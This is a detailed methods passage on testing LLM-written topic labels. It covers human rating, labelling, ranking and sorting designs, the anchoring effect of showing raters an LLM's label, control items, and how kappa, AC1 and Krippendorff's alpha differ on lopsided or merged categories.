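Whoever writes a fixed list and designs the labelling task still makes decisions that can change the results more than rerunning the model does. A company that wants a stable monthly dashboard could therefore run theme extraction ten times on one month's feedback, keep the themes that appear in most runs, and have someone who knows the customers decide on the others. The LLM would then sort each new month's records into that list. The company would need to update the list from time to time, because new kinds of complaint would not have a category.

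## Collecting human judgements of labels

Repeated runs cannot show whether a label is a good one, so testers also collect judgements from people, in four main ways.

| Design | What raters see | What they record | What the tester can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the label | Keywords, sample documents, the LLM's label | Fit from 1 to 5, or yes/no answers | Average fit, agreement between raters |
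| Write a label | Keywords, sample documents | Their own label | Similarity to the LLM's label, or a kappa after grouping the labels into categories |
| Rank labels | Keywords, sample documents, labels in random order without their sources | An order, or the best label | How often each source wins |
| Sort documents | The label and new documents | How well each document fits the label | Agreement between raters, match with the clusters |

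In the first three designs, raters need both keywords and documents. Someone who sees only the keywords can tell whether the label sums them up, but not whether the keywords sum up the documents. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, point out that a topic's highest-scoring documents can make it look too narrow. For example, a reader may see "banning AR-15s" when the topic is gun control. The team therefore samples at random from all documents above a cut-off score, with higher-scoring documents more likely to be chosen. It also helps to leave out documents that were in the LLM's prompt, because a label may fit only those.

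### Rating the label

Wanna and colleagues collected ratings, which show whether people accept a label but not whether a better label exists or whether the label distinguishes its cluster from the others. A rater who sees one cluster at a time may give a vague label such as "biology" a middling score every time.

A low score also doesn't show what is wrong with a topic. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) replaces the scale with three yes-or-no questions about each topic that an LLM found in survey answers: whether the rater can interpret it, whether it fits the survey question, and whether it is too specific. Researchers can then see what to fix from the share of topics that fail each question. LLM labels can also be too broad, so a fourth question about that is worth adding.

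Scores from 1 to 5 are ordered, so the agreement statistic should reflect this. The basic form of Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha has a setting for ordered scales that treats close scores as smaller disagreements.

### Writing a label independently

Human labels are independent of the LLM's only if raters write them before seeing the LLM's. If at least two people label each topic, the tester can also measure how similar their labels are. *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments* (2021) used two annotators in this way to find out whether people understood a topic in the same way. If they do not, the tester can learn little about the LLM from a mismatch between its label and a person's. Even when people agree, an LLM label that differs from theirs may still be good.

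The tester can compare the labels directly by cosine similarity, but a kappa requires categories, so someone first has to decide which labels mean the same thing.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how people review code written by AI, describes a typical procedure for free-text answers. Two researchers separately read 100 random answers and noted recurring ideas. They then compared notes and grouped the ideas into a codebook with a definition and decision rules for each category. Each researcher independently applied the codebook to the remaining answers, and they calculated Cohen's kappa from the results. A kappa obtained this way measures how consistently people apply the finished categories, not how similar the original wordings were.

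Some teams settle every disagreement between coders by discussion, which leaves no independent human labels to compare. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) therefore reports kappas only between the agreed human labels and a machine's labels, not between its two coders.

#### How merging changes the result

*The AI Co-Ethnographer* (2025) distinguishes four relations between labels from two lists: two labels may match, one may contain the other, they may partly overlap, or a label may have no counterpart. These relations can be used to decide which labels to merge. A strict rule merges only matching labels, while a looser one also merges a narrow label into the broad one that contains it, such as "late delivery" into "delivery problems".

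In *Optimizing Generative AI's Accuracy and Transparency in Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025), one person wrote 69 labels for a set of interviews, another wrote 102 for the same interviews, and a third merged these into 106. Some labels were easy to match, such as "Factors leading to Migration" and "Factors influencing Migration". But one person wrote "Career Foundations" where the other wrote "Career Exploration" and "Career Formation", and whether those three are one category or two depends on the rule for merging labels.

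Merging categories never lowers the observed agreement, because it turns disagreements between the merged categories into agreements. Kappa can still fall, because merging also raises the agreement expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) illustrates this with 200 pairs of parents who each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. The last column adds Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, whereas Cohen's kappa estimates it from how often each rater used each category.

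| Categories | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 2 merged | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 3 merged | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 merged | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

For the same answers, merging descriptions 1 and 2 gives the highest Randolph's kappa and the lowest Cohen's kappa. Warrens proved that in almost any table with three or more categories, there is one way to merge categories that raises Cohen's kappa and another that lowers it. *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) extends this result to more than two raters.

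Randolph's kappa has a similar weakness. In *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S*, Warrens (2012) showed that there is always a way of combining categories that raises the two-rater form of this kappa. Adding categories that nobody uses also raises kappa. With an observed agreement of 0.70, kappa is 0.55 for three categories and 0.67 for ten. Free-text labels have no fixed number of categories, so the person who merges the labels also sets the number of categories.

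The tester should therefore write down the merging rule before calculating anything, and report the result under both a strict and a loose version of the rule. Whoever merges the labels should work from one shuffled list that does not show which labels came from the LLM.

Coders can disagree even when they follow a clear rule. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) collected 620 one-sentence interpretations of 50 descriptions of school essays, such as "the ideas should be well argued". Two coders were asked to group interpretations of the same description together if they would pick out the same essays. The coders' groupings had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.24, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance. But for 70 percent of descriptions, their numbers of groups differed by at most one. The number of distinct labels may therefore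 change little with a different coder, while a kappa may change more because it depends on exactly which labels count as the same. If two people merge the labels separately, the tester can calculate the kappa from each version and see how much the results differ.

*Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) matches labels with software, using embeddings and each label's place in its hierarchy. This makes the merging repeatable, but embeddings can fail to separate related topics.

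Clearer category boundaries can greatly improve agreement. In *Graphing the Everyday* (2026), two researchers applied 27 categories to interview statements and reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.32. After refining the boundaries, they reached 0.71 on new statements. Testing on new statements was the right choice because raters may remember how they settled the old ones. But the second test covered only 10 percent of 221 statements, or about 22 statements for 27 categories, so the 0.71 is a very imprecise estimate.

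### Ranking labels from several sources

In a ranking, raters see one cluster with several labels and put the labels in order. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) showed two annotators ten political advertisements, each with labels from three methods in random order. The annotators chose the best label for each advertisement and also rated every label from 1 to 5. The ratings help because a ranking always puts some label first, even if all the labels are bad. Including a human-written label shows whether the LLM does as well as people do.

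The basic statistic is the share of comparisons that each source wins. A ranking of three labels gives three pairwise comparisons, so the same statistic works for rankings of any length. People may also find ranking easier than scoring. Holter's participants rated how open to interpretation each essay description was, and ranked descriptions in sets of three. Their ratings had an alpha of only 0.34. Scores from the rankings correlated slightly better with the intended order of the descriptions than average ratings did (0.85 versus 0.81).

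The choice of items can decide which labels raters prefer. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), three assessors chose between an LLM's score and a crowdsourced score for 20 essays, without knowing which was which, and preferred the LLM's score for 18. But the researchers had picked the 20 essays on which the two scores differed most, and careless crowdworkers' scores are most likely to turn up among such essays. Only a random sample of items can show how often the LLM does better overall.

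Raters should not know where a label came from. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people's evaluations of LLMs reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Removing the source's name may not be enough, because the wording can also reveal the source. Many of the LLM labels in *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (2026) included extra text such as "Here is the topic label". The tester should remove such text, use the same capitalisation throughout and set the same length limit for every source. The number of labels that needed cleaning is worth reporting separately.

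### Sorting new documents

In the other designs, raters judge a label against the documents it is supposed to summarise. A stricter test is whether people can use the label to recognise further documents on the topic. Hoyle and colleagues built their ProxAnn protocol around this task.

A rater first reads 15 keywords and seven sample documents from one topic and writes a label for them. The rater then sees seven more documents, one at a time and in random order, and scores how well each fits that label, from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"). These documents cover the whole range of the topic model's scores, and one is almost unrelated to the topic. Finally, the rater ranks the seven documents from most to least representative. If the topic is good, raters should agree with one another, and their scores should follow the topic model's.

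Hoyle and colleagues applied the protocol to 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. They fitted three 50-topic models to each collection and tested eight topics from each model. At least four crowdworkers judged each topic, and at least three remained after the researchers removed careless ones. For the fit scores, the average alpha was between 0.55 and 0.71 on Wikipedia, depending on the topic model, and between 0.31 and 0.37 on the bills. The average reached 0.80 on clusters built from Wikipedia's categories, so the task was clear enough, and the lower figures probably reflect vaguer topics and harder texts.

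Raters can word their labels differently and still sort documents the same way. For one baseball topic, they wrote "Former MLB players", "American baseball league" and "Professional baseball facts and figures", and their scores had an alpha of 0.98. But for a topic about federal spending, where the labels included "Legislative Acts" and "Specific government spending limitation Bills", alpha was −0.15, below the level expected by chance.

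#### An LLM in place of a rater

Hoyle and colleagues also gave the task to LLMs, but had the LLM compare the seven documents two at a time, in both orders, instead of ranking them all at once. A statistical model then turned the comparisons into a ranking. They ran the whole procedure five times for each topic and averaged the answers.

They then estimated the probability that an LLM's answers would be at least as close to the other raters' answers as those of a randomly chosen person. This was 0.56 to 0.71 for GPT-4o mini and 0.22 to 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the task and the collection. GPT-4o mini passed their statistical test as a substitute for a crowdworker when they compared answers document by document, though the test included a small allowance in the LLM's favour. Each person had judged only one topic, so the researchers had to combine answers from different people into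 artificial raters.

The LLMs did less well at ranking topics by quality. Their rankings had a correlation of at most 0.51 with the human ranking, and usually much less. Individual people's rankings agreed no better with those of the other people, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.41. *Rating the Pitch* calls agreement among people the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective questions. LLMs can exceed that ceiling, however, because an average of five LLM answers can be steadier than one person's answer and so come closer to the group's.

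An LLM can also interpret a topic more narrowly than people do. GPT-4o mini named the baseball topic "Major League Baseball Players and Achievements" and rated the biography of a lesser-known pitcher 3.2 out of 5 for fit, while every person rated it 5. An LLM standing in for a person replaces only one rater, so it cannot provide the disagreement among several people that is one of the best signs of a bad topic.

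#### Testing an LLM's label this way

ProxAnn raters sort documents by their own labels, so the results mainly measure topic quality. To test an LLM's label, the tester gives raters that label but hides the keywords and sample documents. If they sort badly, the cause may be the cluster rather than the label, so a second group should sort the same documents using a label written by a person. Any difference between the groups then comes from the labels.

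In a quicker version, raters see one document and four labels and choose the label that fits best. Guessing gives 25 percent correct. If the wrong labels come from closely related topics, the task also tests whether the right label is specific enough.

### Who rates, and how many

The best raters are the people who will use the labels. Crowdworkers can judge whether a label makes sense to a general reader, but they may not know whether a specialist would use the term. Experts cost more. Researchers who rate their own system's labels, as Wanna's team did, may favour the result they hope for.

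Payment also affects the answers. Hoyle and colleagues asked raters to give the answers that most other people would agree with, and paid a $1.50 bonus to those whose rankings closely matched the average. This discourages careless work but also gives raters a reason to suppress unusual opinions, so agreement may be higher than if they had said what they thought.

Averaging over more raters makes scores steadier. If *r* is the reliability of one person's scores, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing estimates the reliability of an average over *n* people:

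$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If *r* is roughly 0.34, the alpha from Holter and colleagues, the average rating has a reliability of 0.61 with three raters, 0.72 with five and 0.86 with twelve. Their study had about twelve ratings for each description, which helps explain why the average ratings correlated at 0.91 with the scores from the rankings, although individuals often disagreed. Three raters may be enough where people mostly agree, as on a clear topic, but five is a safer minimum for subjective scores. Averaging does not remove the disagreement, so a report should give the agreement between individuals as well as the average.

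### Seeing the LLM's label first

People who see a suggested label tend to accept it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main experiment, crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40 percent of the themes GPT-4 had assigned. When other crowdworkers saw GPT-4's themes as suggestions, the figure rose to 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect.

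The change also made GPT-4 look much better. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added themes, was 0.47 against the unassisted crowd's labels and 0.79 against the labels of the crowd that had seen its suggestions. The number of excerpts labelled "Basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions did not save time, but people who saw them felt more confident.

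Some of the suggestions may have been improvements, since a person choosing among 20 themes can overlook one that applies. The experiment cannot show whether they were, because the themes are open to interpretation and there is no trusted standard to compare the labels against. Either way, labels from people who have seen the LLM's answer are not independent evidence about that answer.

A model's suggestions can also influence experts. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India, with and without GPT-4's suggestions. The experts agreed with 71 percent of GPT-4's assignments when they saw its suggestions and 44 percent when they didn't. They also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions. Earlier, two of the experts had drawn up a topic list while looking at GPT-4's list of 22 topics, and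 two had done so without it. The pair who saw GPT-4's list ended with 12 topics, mostly taken from it, and the other pair ended with 27. Some of that difference could be personal style, since each group had only two people, but the results are consistent with those of the larger experiment.

Reviewing is still a good way to improve labels. In *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web*, two annotators reviewed all the LLM's labels, reworded unclear ones and merged overlapping topics. But the share of labels that reviewers leave unchanged is a poor measure of human agreement. A study that measures agreement should have raters submit their own label before seeing the LLM's. They can then rate the LLM's label in the same session, which combines the first two designs.

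### Control items and a rating sheet

A control item is one whose right answer the tester already knows. ProxAnn's ranking step includes an Amazon review of kitchen sponges, and anyone who ranks it highly is not paying attention. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in questions on which nearly everyone had agreed in a pilot. People failed 11.6 percent of these, and the rate did not differ significantly between those who saw LLM suggestions and those who did not. Control items that catch careless raters may therefore miss attentive ones who lean on the LLM.

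The most useful control for topic labels is a real label swapped in from another topic. If nearly all the LLM's labels are good, a rater who approves everything looks the same as a careful one unless some items have labels that should be rejected. Labels from distant topics test whether raters are paying attention, and labels from neighbouring topics test whether they notice a name that is only roughly right. Perhaps one item in five should be a control.

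The invented sheet below is for a collection of biology articles. The rater fills in and submits the second column before the third appears, and never sees the last column.

| Keywords and sample titles | Your own label | Label to rate | Fit, 1 to 5 | Tester's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon, forests, biomass; "Carbon uptake in alpine forests", "Tree growth in warm years" | Forest carbon | Carbon cycle in forests | 5 | LLM's label |
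| bees, pollen, nectar; "Bee visits to orchards", "How bumblebees choose flowers" | Bee pollination | Plant biology | 2 | LLM's label |
| earthworms, soil, burrows; "Earthworms and drainage", "Leaf litter in garden soil" | Earthworms | Bird migration | 1 | Control, distant topic |
| algae, lakes, phosphorus; "Algal blooms in Swiss lakes", "Farm runoff and water quality" | Algal blooms | Fish populations in lakes | 4 | Control, neighbouring topic |

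A real sheet would have full abstracts, more items and a box for comments, with the items in a different random order for each rater. This rater was paying attention, since they gave "Bird migration" a 1. But their 4 for "Fish populations in lakes" is too generous, because neither title is about fish. If several raters do the same, a 4 for one of the LLM's labels may mean only that the label matches the general subject. The tester should then report the average for the swapped labels next to the average for the LLM's labels, and keep the controls out of the LLM's score.

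## Calculating agreement beyond chance

The simplest summary of agreement between raters is observed agreement, or Po, the proportion of rater pairs that gave an item the same category. Po is hard to interpret without knowing how often raters would agree by guessing. Two raters who chose topics at random, with each topic equally likely, would agree on half of the messages if there were two topics and on one in twenty if there were twenty. Agreement of 60 percent is therefore poor with two topics and good with twenty. Chance-corrected statistics such as kappa subtract the agreement expected from guessing. They use the same formula but estimate that expected agreement differently, so for some sets of ratings one statistic is near 0 and another is near 1.

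### The common formula

Suppose two raters both recognise the right category for a share κ of the items and guess on the rest, where they agree with probability Pe. Their observed agreement is then

$$P_o = \kappa + (1-\kappa)P_e$$

and solving for κ gives

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The numerator of κ is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. If observed agreement (Po) is 0.70 and chance agreement (Pe) is 0.40, the raters achieved 0.30 of a possible 0.60, so κ is 0.50. The score is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

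With more than two raters, the agreement on each item is the pairwise exact match across raters instead of repeated runs. For three raters, a unanimous item scores 1. A two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. Po is the average of these scores over all items.

Nobody can see which ratings were guesses, so Pe has to come from an assumption about how people guess.

### How each statistic defines chance

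As an invented example, an LLM and a member of staff each sort 100 phone-shop messages into three topics, and they agree on 70.

| | Billing | Product fault | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Staff member | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Average | 50% | 35% | 15% |

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, assumes that each rater guesses in proportion to their own use of the categories, so Pe is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.38. Scott's pi, from 1955, assumes that both raters guess in proportion to the average of their shares, so Pe is 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15², or 0.395. The two statistics differ only when the raters use the categories differently, and Cohen's kappa is then slightly higher for the same Po. An LLM that overuses "billing" therefore scores slightly higher on Cohen's kappa than on Scott's pi, although overusing the label will usually lower Po.

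Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends Scott's pi to any number of raters by averaging each category's share of the labels over all of them. It treats raters as interchangeable, which suits repeated runs of one prompt or a pool of people who each rate different items. Conger's kappa extends Cohen's and suits a fixed panel, such as one LLM and two particular experts who all rate every item.

Randolph's kappa sets Pe to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of categories. With three topics, Pe is 0.333 however the raters used them.

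The AC1 statistic rests on a different idea of guessing. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that raters guess on only some of the items, and that agreement by chance requires at least one of them to be guessing. People who guessed all the time would spread their answers evenly, so an even spread suggests a lot of guessing and a lopsided one suggests little. If $p_j$ is the average share of category $j$, this gives

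$$P_e = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

which is 0.303 here.

Krippendorff's alpha is usually written as 1 − Do/De, where Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and De is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set. When categories have no order, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, apart from a small correction that shrinks as the number of ratings grows. Alpha also works when some ratings are missing, though Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, notes that items with a single rating have to be left out.

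| Statistic | Source of chance agreement | Pe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own category shares | 0.380 | 0.52 |
| Scott's pi (Fleiss' kappa for several raters) | Average category shares | 0.395 | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Average category shares, with a small correction | 0.392 | 0.51 |
| Randolph's kappa | The number of categories | 0.333 | 0.55 |
| AC1 | How evenly raters spread their answers | 0.303 | 0.57 |

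The scores are close because the messages are spread fairly evenly over the topics. The scores differ widely when nearly all the ratings fall in one category.

### When one category dominates

*Free-Marginal Multirater Kappa* (Randolph, 2005) illustrates the problem with two sets of ratings that have the same observed agreement, 0.67. Three raters sorting four items into two categories, A and B, are enough to reproduce the figures.

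| Item | Balanced ratings | Lopsided ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A | A, A, A |
| 2 | B, B, B | A, A, A |
| 3 | A, A, B | A, A, B |
| 4 | A, B, B | A, A, B |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both sets have two unanimous items and two splits. In the balanced set, each category gets half the ratings, so Pe for Fleiss' kappa is 0.5. In the lopsided set, A gets ten of the twelve ratings, and Pe rises to (5/6)² + (1/6)², or 0.72, which is more than the raters achieved. (One passage in Randolph's article misprints the −0.20 as −0.02.)

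Ratings of LLM labels are often lopsided because most of the labels are acceptable. Suppose three raters judge 100 labels as acceptable or not. All three accept 90 of them, and two of the three accept the other 10. The observed agreement, Po, is (90 + 10/3)/100, or 0.93, and 97 percent of the individual ratings are "acceptable".

| Statistic | Pe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.936 | −0.03 |
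| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.935 | −0.03 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.500 | 0.87 |
| AC1 | 0.064 | 0.93 |

The scores differ because each statistic compares the raters with a different kind of guesser. Fleiss' kappa compares them with people who ignore the labels and tick "acceptable" 97 percent of the time. Such people would agree on 94 percent of pairs, so agreement of 93 percent is no evidence that anyone read the labels. Randolph's kappa compares the raters with people who toss coins, and the raters clearly agreed more often than that. With two categories, Pe for AC1 equals the probability that two of Fleiss' guessers would disagree, so the Pe values for AC1 and Fleiss' kappa add up to 1. These values move further apart as the ratings become more lopsided.

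This relationship can make the statistics move in opposite directions, so whether agreement appears to improve can depend on which one is calculated. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four LLM systems labelled the annual reports of US companies for terms in their debt agreements. When a change in the rule for which documents counted moved the share of positive cases closer to one half, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.8215 to 0.8339, while AC1 fell from 0.9123 to 0.9062.

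Kappa is uninformative when one or both raters use only one category. If one rater accepts every label, Cohen's Pe equals Po, so kappa is 0 even when the other rater accepts 97 out of 100. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about harm from AI, where two annotators checked a system's output and found nearly all of it correct. If both raters use the same category for every item, Po and Pe are both 1 and kappa is 0 divided by 0. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compared two models' labels for research papers, reports kappa as undefined for one such set and gives raw agreement and AC1 instead.

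#### Is the low score wrong?

Gwet argues that Cohen's kappa underestimates reliability when most cases belong to one category. In a simulation in which 95 percent of cases belonged to one category and two raters each guessed on 5 percent of them, Cohen's kappa was on average 32 to 39 percent below the true reliability. The two-rater form of Randolph's kappa was 4 to 5 percent too low, and AC1 was less than 1 percent too low. However, the simulated raters tossed a coin whenever they guessed and were always right otherwise, as AC1 assumes. Careless raters who have noticed that most labels are fine are more likely to tick "acceptable" than to toss a coin.

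*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's argument that AC1 replaces kappa with a measure of something else rather than repairing it. This fits the label example, where both scores are correct but measure different things.

The ratings contain no evidence of whether the raters can recognise a bad label, so neither score can show this. Ten of the 100 labels drew one rejection each, and none drew more. Either all the labels are good and the rejections were slips, or the raters approve of almost everything. If all three raters had rejected one of the labels they all accepted, Fleiss' kappa would have risen from −0.03 to 0.20 and AC1 would have stayed at 0.93.

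The tester gets the missing evidence by mixing in control items, such as labels swapped in from other topics. Suppose the sheet also contained 25 control items.

| Ratings | Po | Fleiss' kappa | Randolph's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels only | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| With 25 controls, all three raters reject every one | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| With 25 controls, all three accept 20 and two accept the other 5 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

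Randolph's kappa and AC1 hardly distinguish the careful raters in the middle row from the useless ones in the bottom row, whereas Fleiss' kappa distinguishes them clearly. But its value depends on how many controls the tester added, since 100 controls that everyone rejected would raise it to 0.93. The proportion of controls that raters rejected is therefore the better figure to report.

For *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test set for models that analyse video, a second annotator repeated the quality checks, in which most items had been rated "acceptable". The two annotators agreed on 91 percent of items, with an AC1 of 0.879, and the paper concludes that the checks are highly reliable. But these figures do not show how often the annotators agreed that an item was unacceptable, and the purpose of a quality check is to find such items.

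### The case for and against 1/*k*

Randolph's kappa is meant for raters who can use each category as often as they like. Someone told to pick the 20 best labels out of 100 has a quota, so the share of labels in each category is known before the rating starts, and it makes sense to calculate chance agreement from those shares. Raters of topic labels usually have no quota. Randolph therefore argues that chance agreement should be calculated as if every category were equally likely, whatever shares the raters produce. As a result, raters do not get a lower score merely because the LLM wrote good labels.

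Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed the two-rater version of Randolph's kappa in 1954, and Scott objected to it a year later. Raters rarely use all categories equally, so 1/*k* understates how often they would agree by chance. 1/*k* also depends on the number of categories, which the designer of the list chooses. With an observed agreement of 0.67, Randolph's kappa changes with the number of categories as follows.

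| Number of categories | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randolph's kappa | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

With ten or more topics, Randolph's kappa is practically the same as raw agreement. That is reasonable if the raters use all the topics. But if 80 percent of the documents belong to one topic out of twenty, two raters who put nearly everything in that topic will agree most of the time without reading the documents, while chance agreement in the formula is still only 5 percent.

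Unused categories also count towards *k*, so adding an "unclear" option that nobody chooses to a two-category task raises the score in the table from 0.33 to 0.50. If testers count the categories that raters were offered, and say so, they at least cannot choose the better figure afterwards.

### Scoring free-text labels with alpha

The statistics so far treat two labels as either the same or different. Krippendorff's alpha can also account for how much labels differ, as it does for ordered scales, because Do and De can be averages of any distance between two ratings. For free-text labels, the distance can be one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

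Suppose two people name three clusters, with these invented distances.

| Cluster | First person | Second person | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forest carbon | Carbon cycle in forests | 0.2 |
| 2 | Cell biology | Cellular biology | 0.1 |
| 3 | Earthworms | Soil ecology | 0.4 |

The observed disagreement, Do, is the average of the three distances, 0.233. The expected disagreement, De, is the average distance over all 15 pairs that the six labels form. Three of these are the pairs above, and the other 12 compare labels from different clusters. If those 12 have an average distance of 0.7, De is (12 × 0.7 + 0.7)/15, or 0.607, and alpha is 1 − 0.233/0.607, or 0.62. With exact matching, every distance would be 1, so Do and De would be equal and alpha would be 0.

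This is nearly the same calculation as the cosine adjusted with the different-topic baseline, which would give 0.67 here. The two differ slightly because De includes the same-cluster pairs, and the difference shrinks as the number of clusters grows. Alpha's advantage is that it handles several raters and missing labels without further work. The package *krippendorffsalpha* (2021) accepts any user-supplied distance function and calculates bootstrap intervals.

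*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) points out that a poor distance function adds to the measured disagreement, and that this added disagreement looks the same as disagreement caused by a difficult task or an ambiguous item. If the encoder puts "earthworms" and "soil ecology" too far apart, alpha falls even though the raters' labels have not changed. It is worth calculating alpha with two encoders and reading the pairs of labels on which the encoders differ most.

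### Several statistics on the same ratings

A study of real topic labels shows how much the choice of statistic can matter. *Topic classification of synchrotron experiment proposals using the OpenAlex model* (Tan, Clark and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAlex's topic classifier could label proposals for experiments at a research facility in Grenoble that produces intense X-rays. The classifier is a trained neural network that chooses from 4,516 topics. An LLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had named the clusters behind those topics, using the titles of the 250 most cited papers in each.

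Eighteen experts, all co-authors of the paper, judged 626 topics predicted for 209 proposals. Three experts rated each proposal's topics as "relevant", "unclear" or "not relevant". The second column shows the observed agreement, calculated from Randolph's kappa for three categories.

| Discipline | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Randolph's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
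| Chemistry | 0.70 | 0.463 | 0.547 | 0.574 |
| Hard condensed matter | 0.77 | 0.511 | 0.652 | 0.616 |
| Applied materials | 0.68 | 0.391 | 0.514 | 0.497 |
| Soft condensed matter | 0.63 | 0.418 | 0.443 | 0.614 |
| Others | 0.63 | 0.381 | 0.440 | 0.513 |
| All | 0.68 | 0.445 | 0.525 | 0.572 |

Alpha is higher than Fleiss' kappa mainly because it accounts for the order of the categories. It treats "relevant" against "unclear" as a smaller disagreement than "relevant" against "not relevant", while the two kappas treat both disagreements as equal. If alpha ignored order, it would be almost identical to Fleiss' kappa on this many ratings.

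The comparison between disciplines also depends on the statistic. Experts in hard condensed matter agreed with each other far more than experts in soft condensed matter did by Randolph's kappa, but the two groups agreed equally well by alpha. Many of the disagreements in soft condensed matter were probably between "unclear" and one of the other answers. Applied materials ranked below soft condensed matter by Fleiss' kappa and alpha, but above it by Randolph's kappa.

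Some of the disagreement came from the labels. Reviewers found several names vague, such as "High-pressure geophysics and materials", which seems to join two different fields. The accompanying descriptions sometimes contradicted the names, so Tan and colleagues removed the descriptions early in the exercise. Even so, if a topic counts as right when its average rating is at least two thirds of the way to "relevant", 92 percent of proposals had at least one right topic, and on average 56 percent of the topics predicted for a proposal were right.

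*Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* illustrates the effect of a dominant category. Three LLMs each sorted arguments into four types or "none" in three separate runs. The paper reports alpha over all nine labels per item but no other chance-corrected statistic. Alpha and the share of items in each category are enough to estimate observed agreement and Randolph's kappa.

| Genre | Share of items in the largest category | Krippendorff's alpha | Observed agreement (estimated) | Randolph's kappa (estimated) |
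|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 56.5% | 0.748 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Legal | 83.5% | 0.551 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Everyday | 93.9% | 0.582 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The models were most consistent on mathematics by alpha, but on everyday arguments by the other two columns. The paper warns against reading the low alphas as poor reliability, since the models agreed most often in the genres where one type dominates. The high figures in the last column should be read with equal caution. The models labelled 94 percent of everyday arguments "inference", so the 99 everyday items provide very little evidence of whether they can recognise any other type.

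### Reading a value

A kappa from a small sample is imprecise. In an example from Gwet's paper on alpha, four observers sort 12 units into five categories. The five chance-corrected statistics range only from 0.74 to 0.78, but the 95 percent confidence interval for alpha runs from 0.42 to 1. If the observers are also treated as a sample from a larger group, the interval widens to between 0.31 and 1. Adding items matters much more here than the choice of statistic.

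When most ratings fall in one category, even more items are needed. In Gwet's simulation with 95 percent of cases in one category, Cohen's kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.16 across samples of 100 cases, against about 0.03 for AC1. Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow for such data. In the example of the 100 labels, the bootstrap interval for Fleiss' kappa is about −0.06 to −0.01. The original ratings include no label that all three raters rejected, so no resample can include one, yet a single such label would raise the score to 0.20.

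The items must also be independent. Tan and colleagues' experts rated three topics for nearly every proposal, and a badly written proposal could cause disagreement on all three. A confidence interval for that study should come from resampling the 209 proposals, not the 626 topics.

Many papers translate the number into words from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977.

| Kappa | Description |
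|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect |

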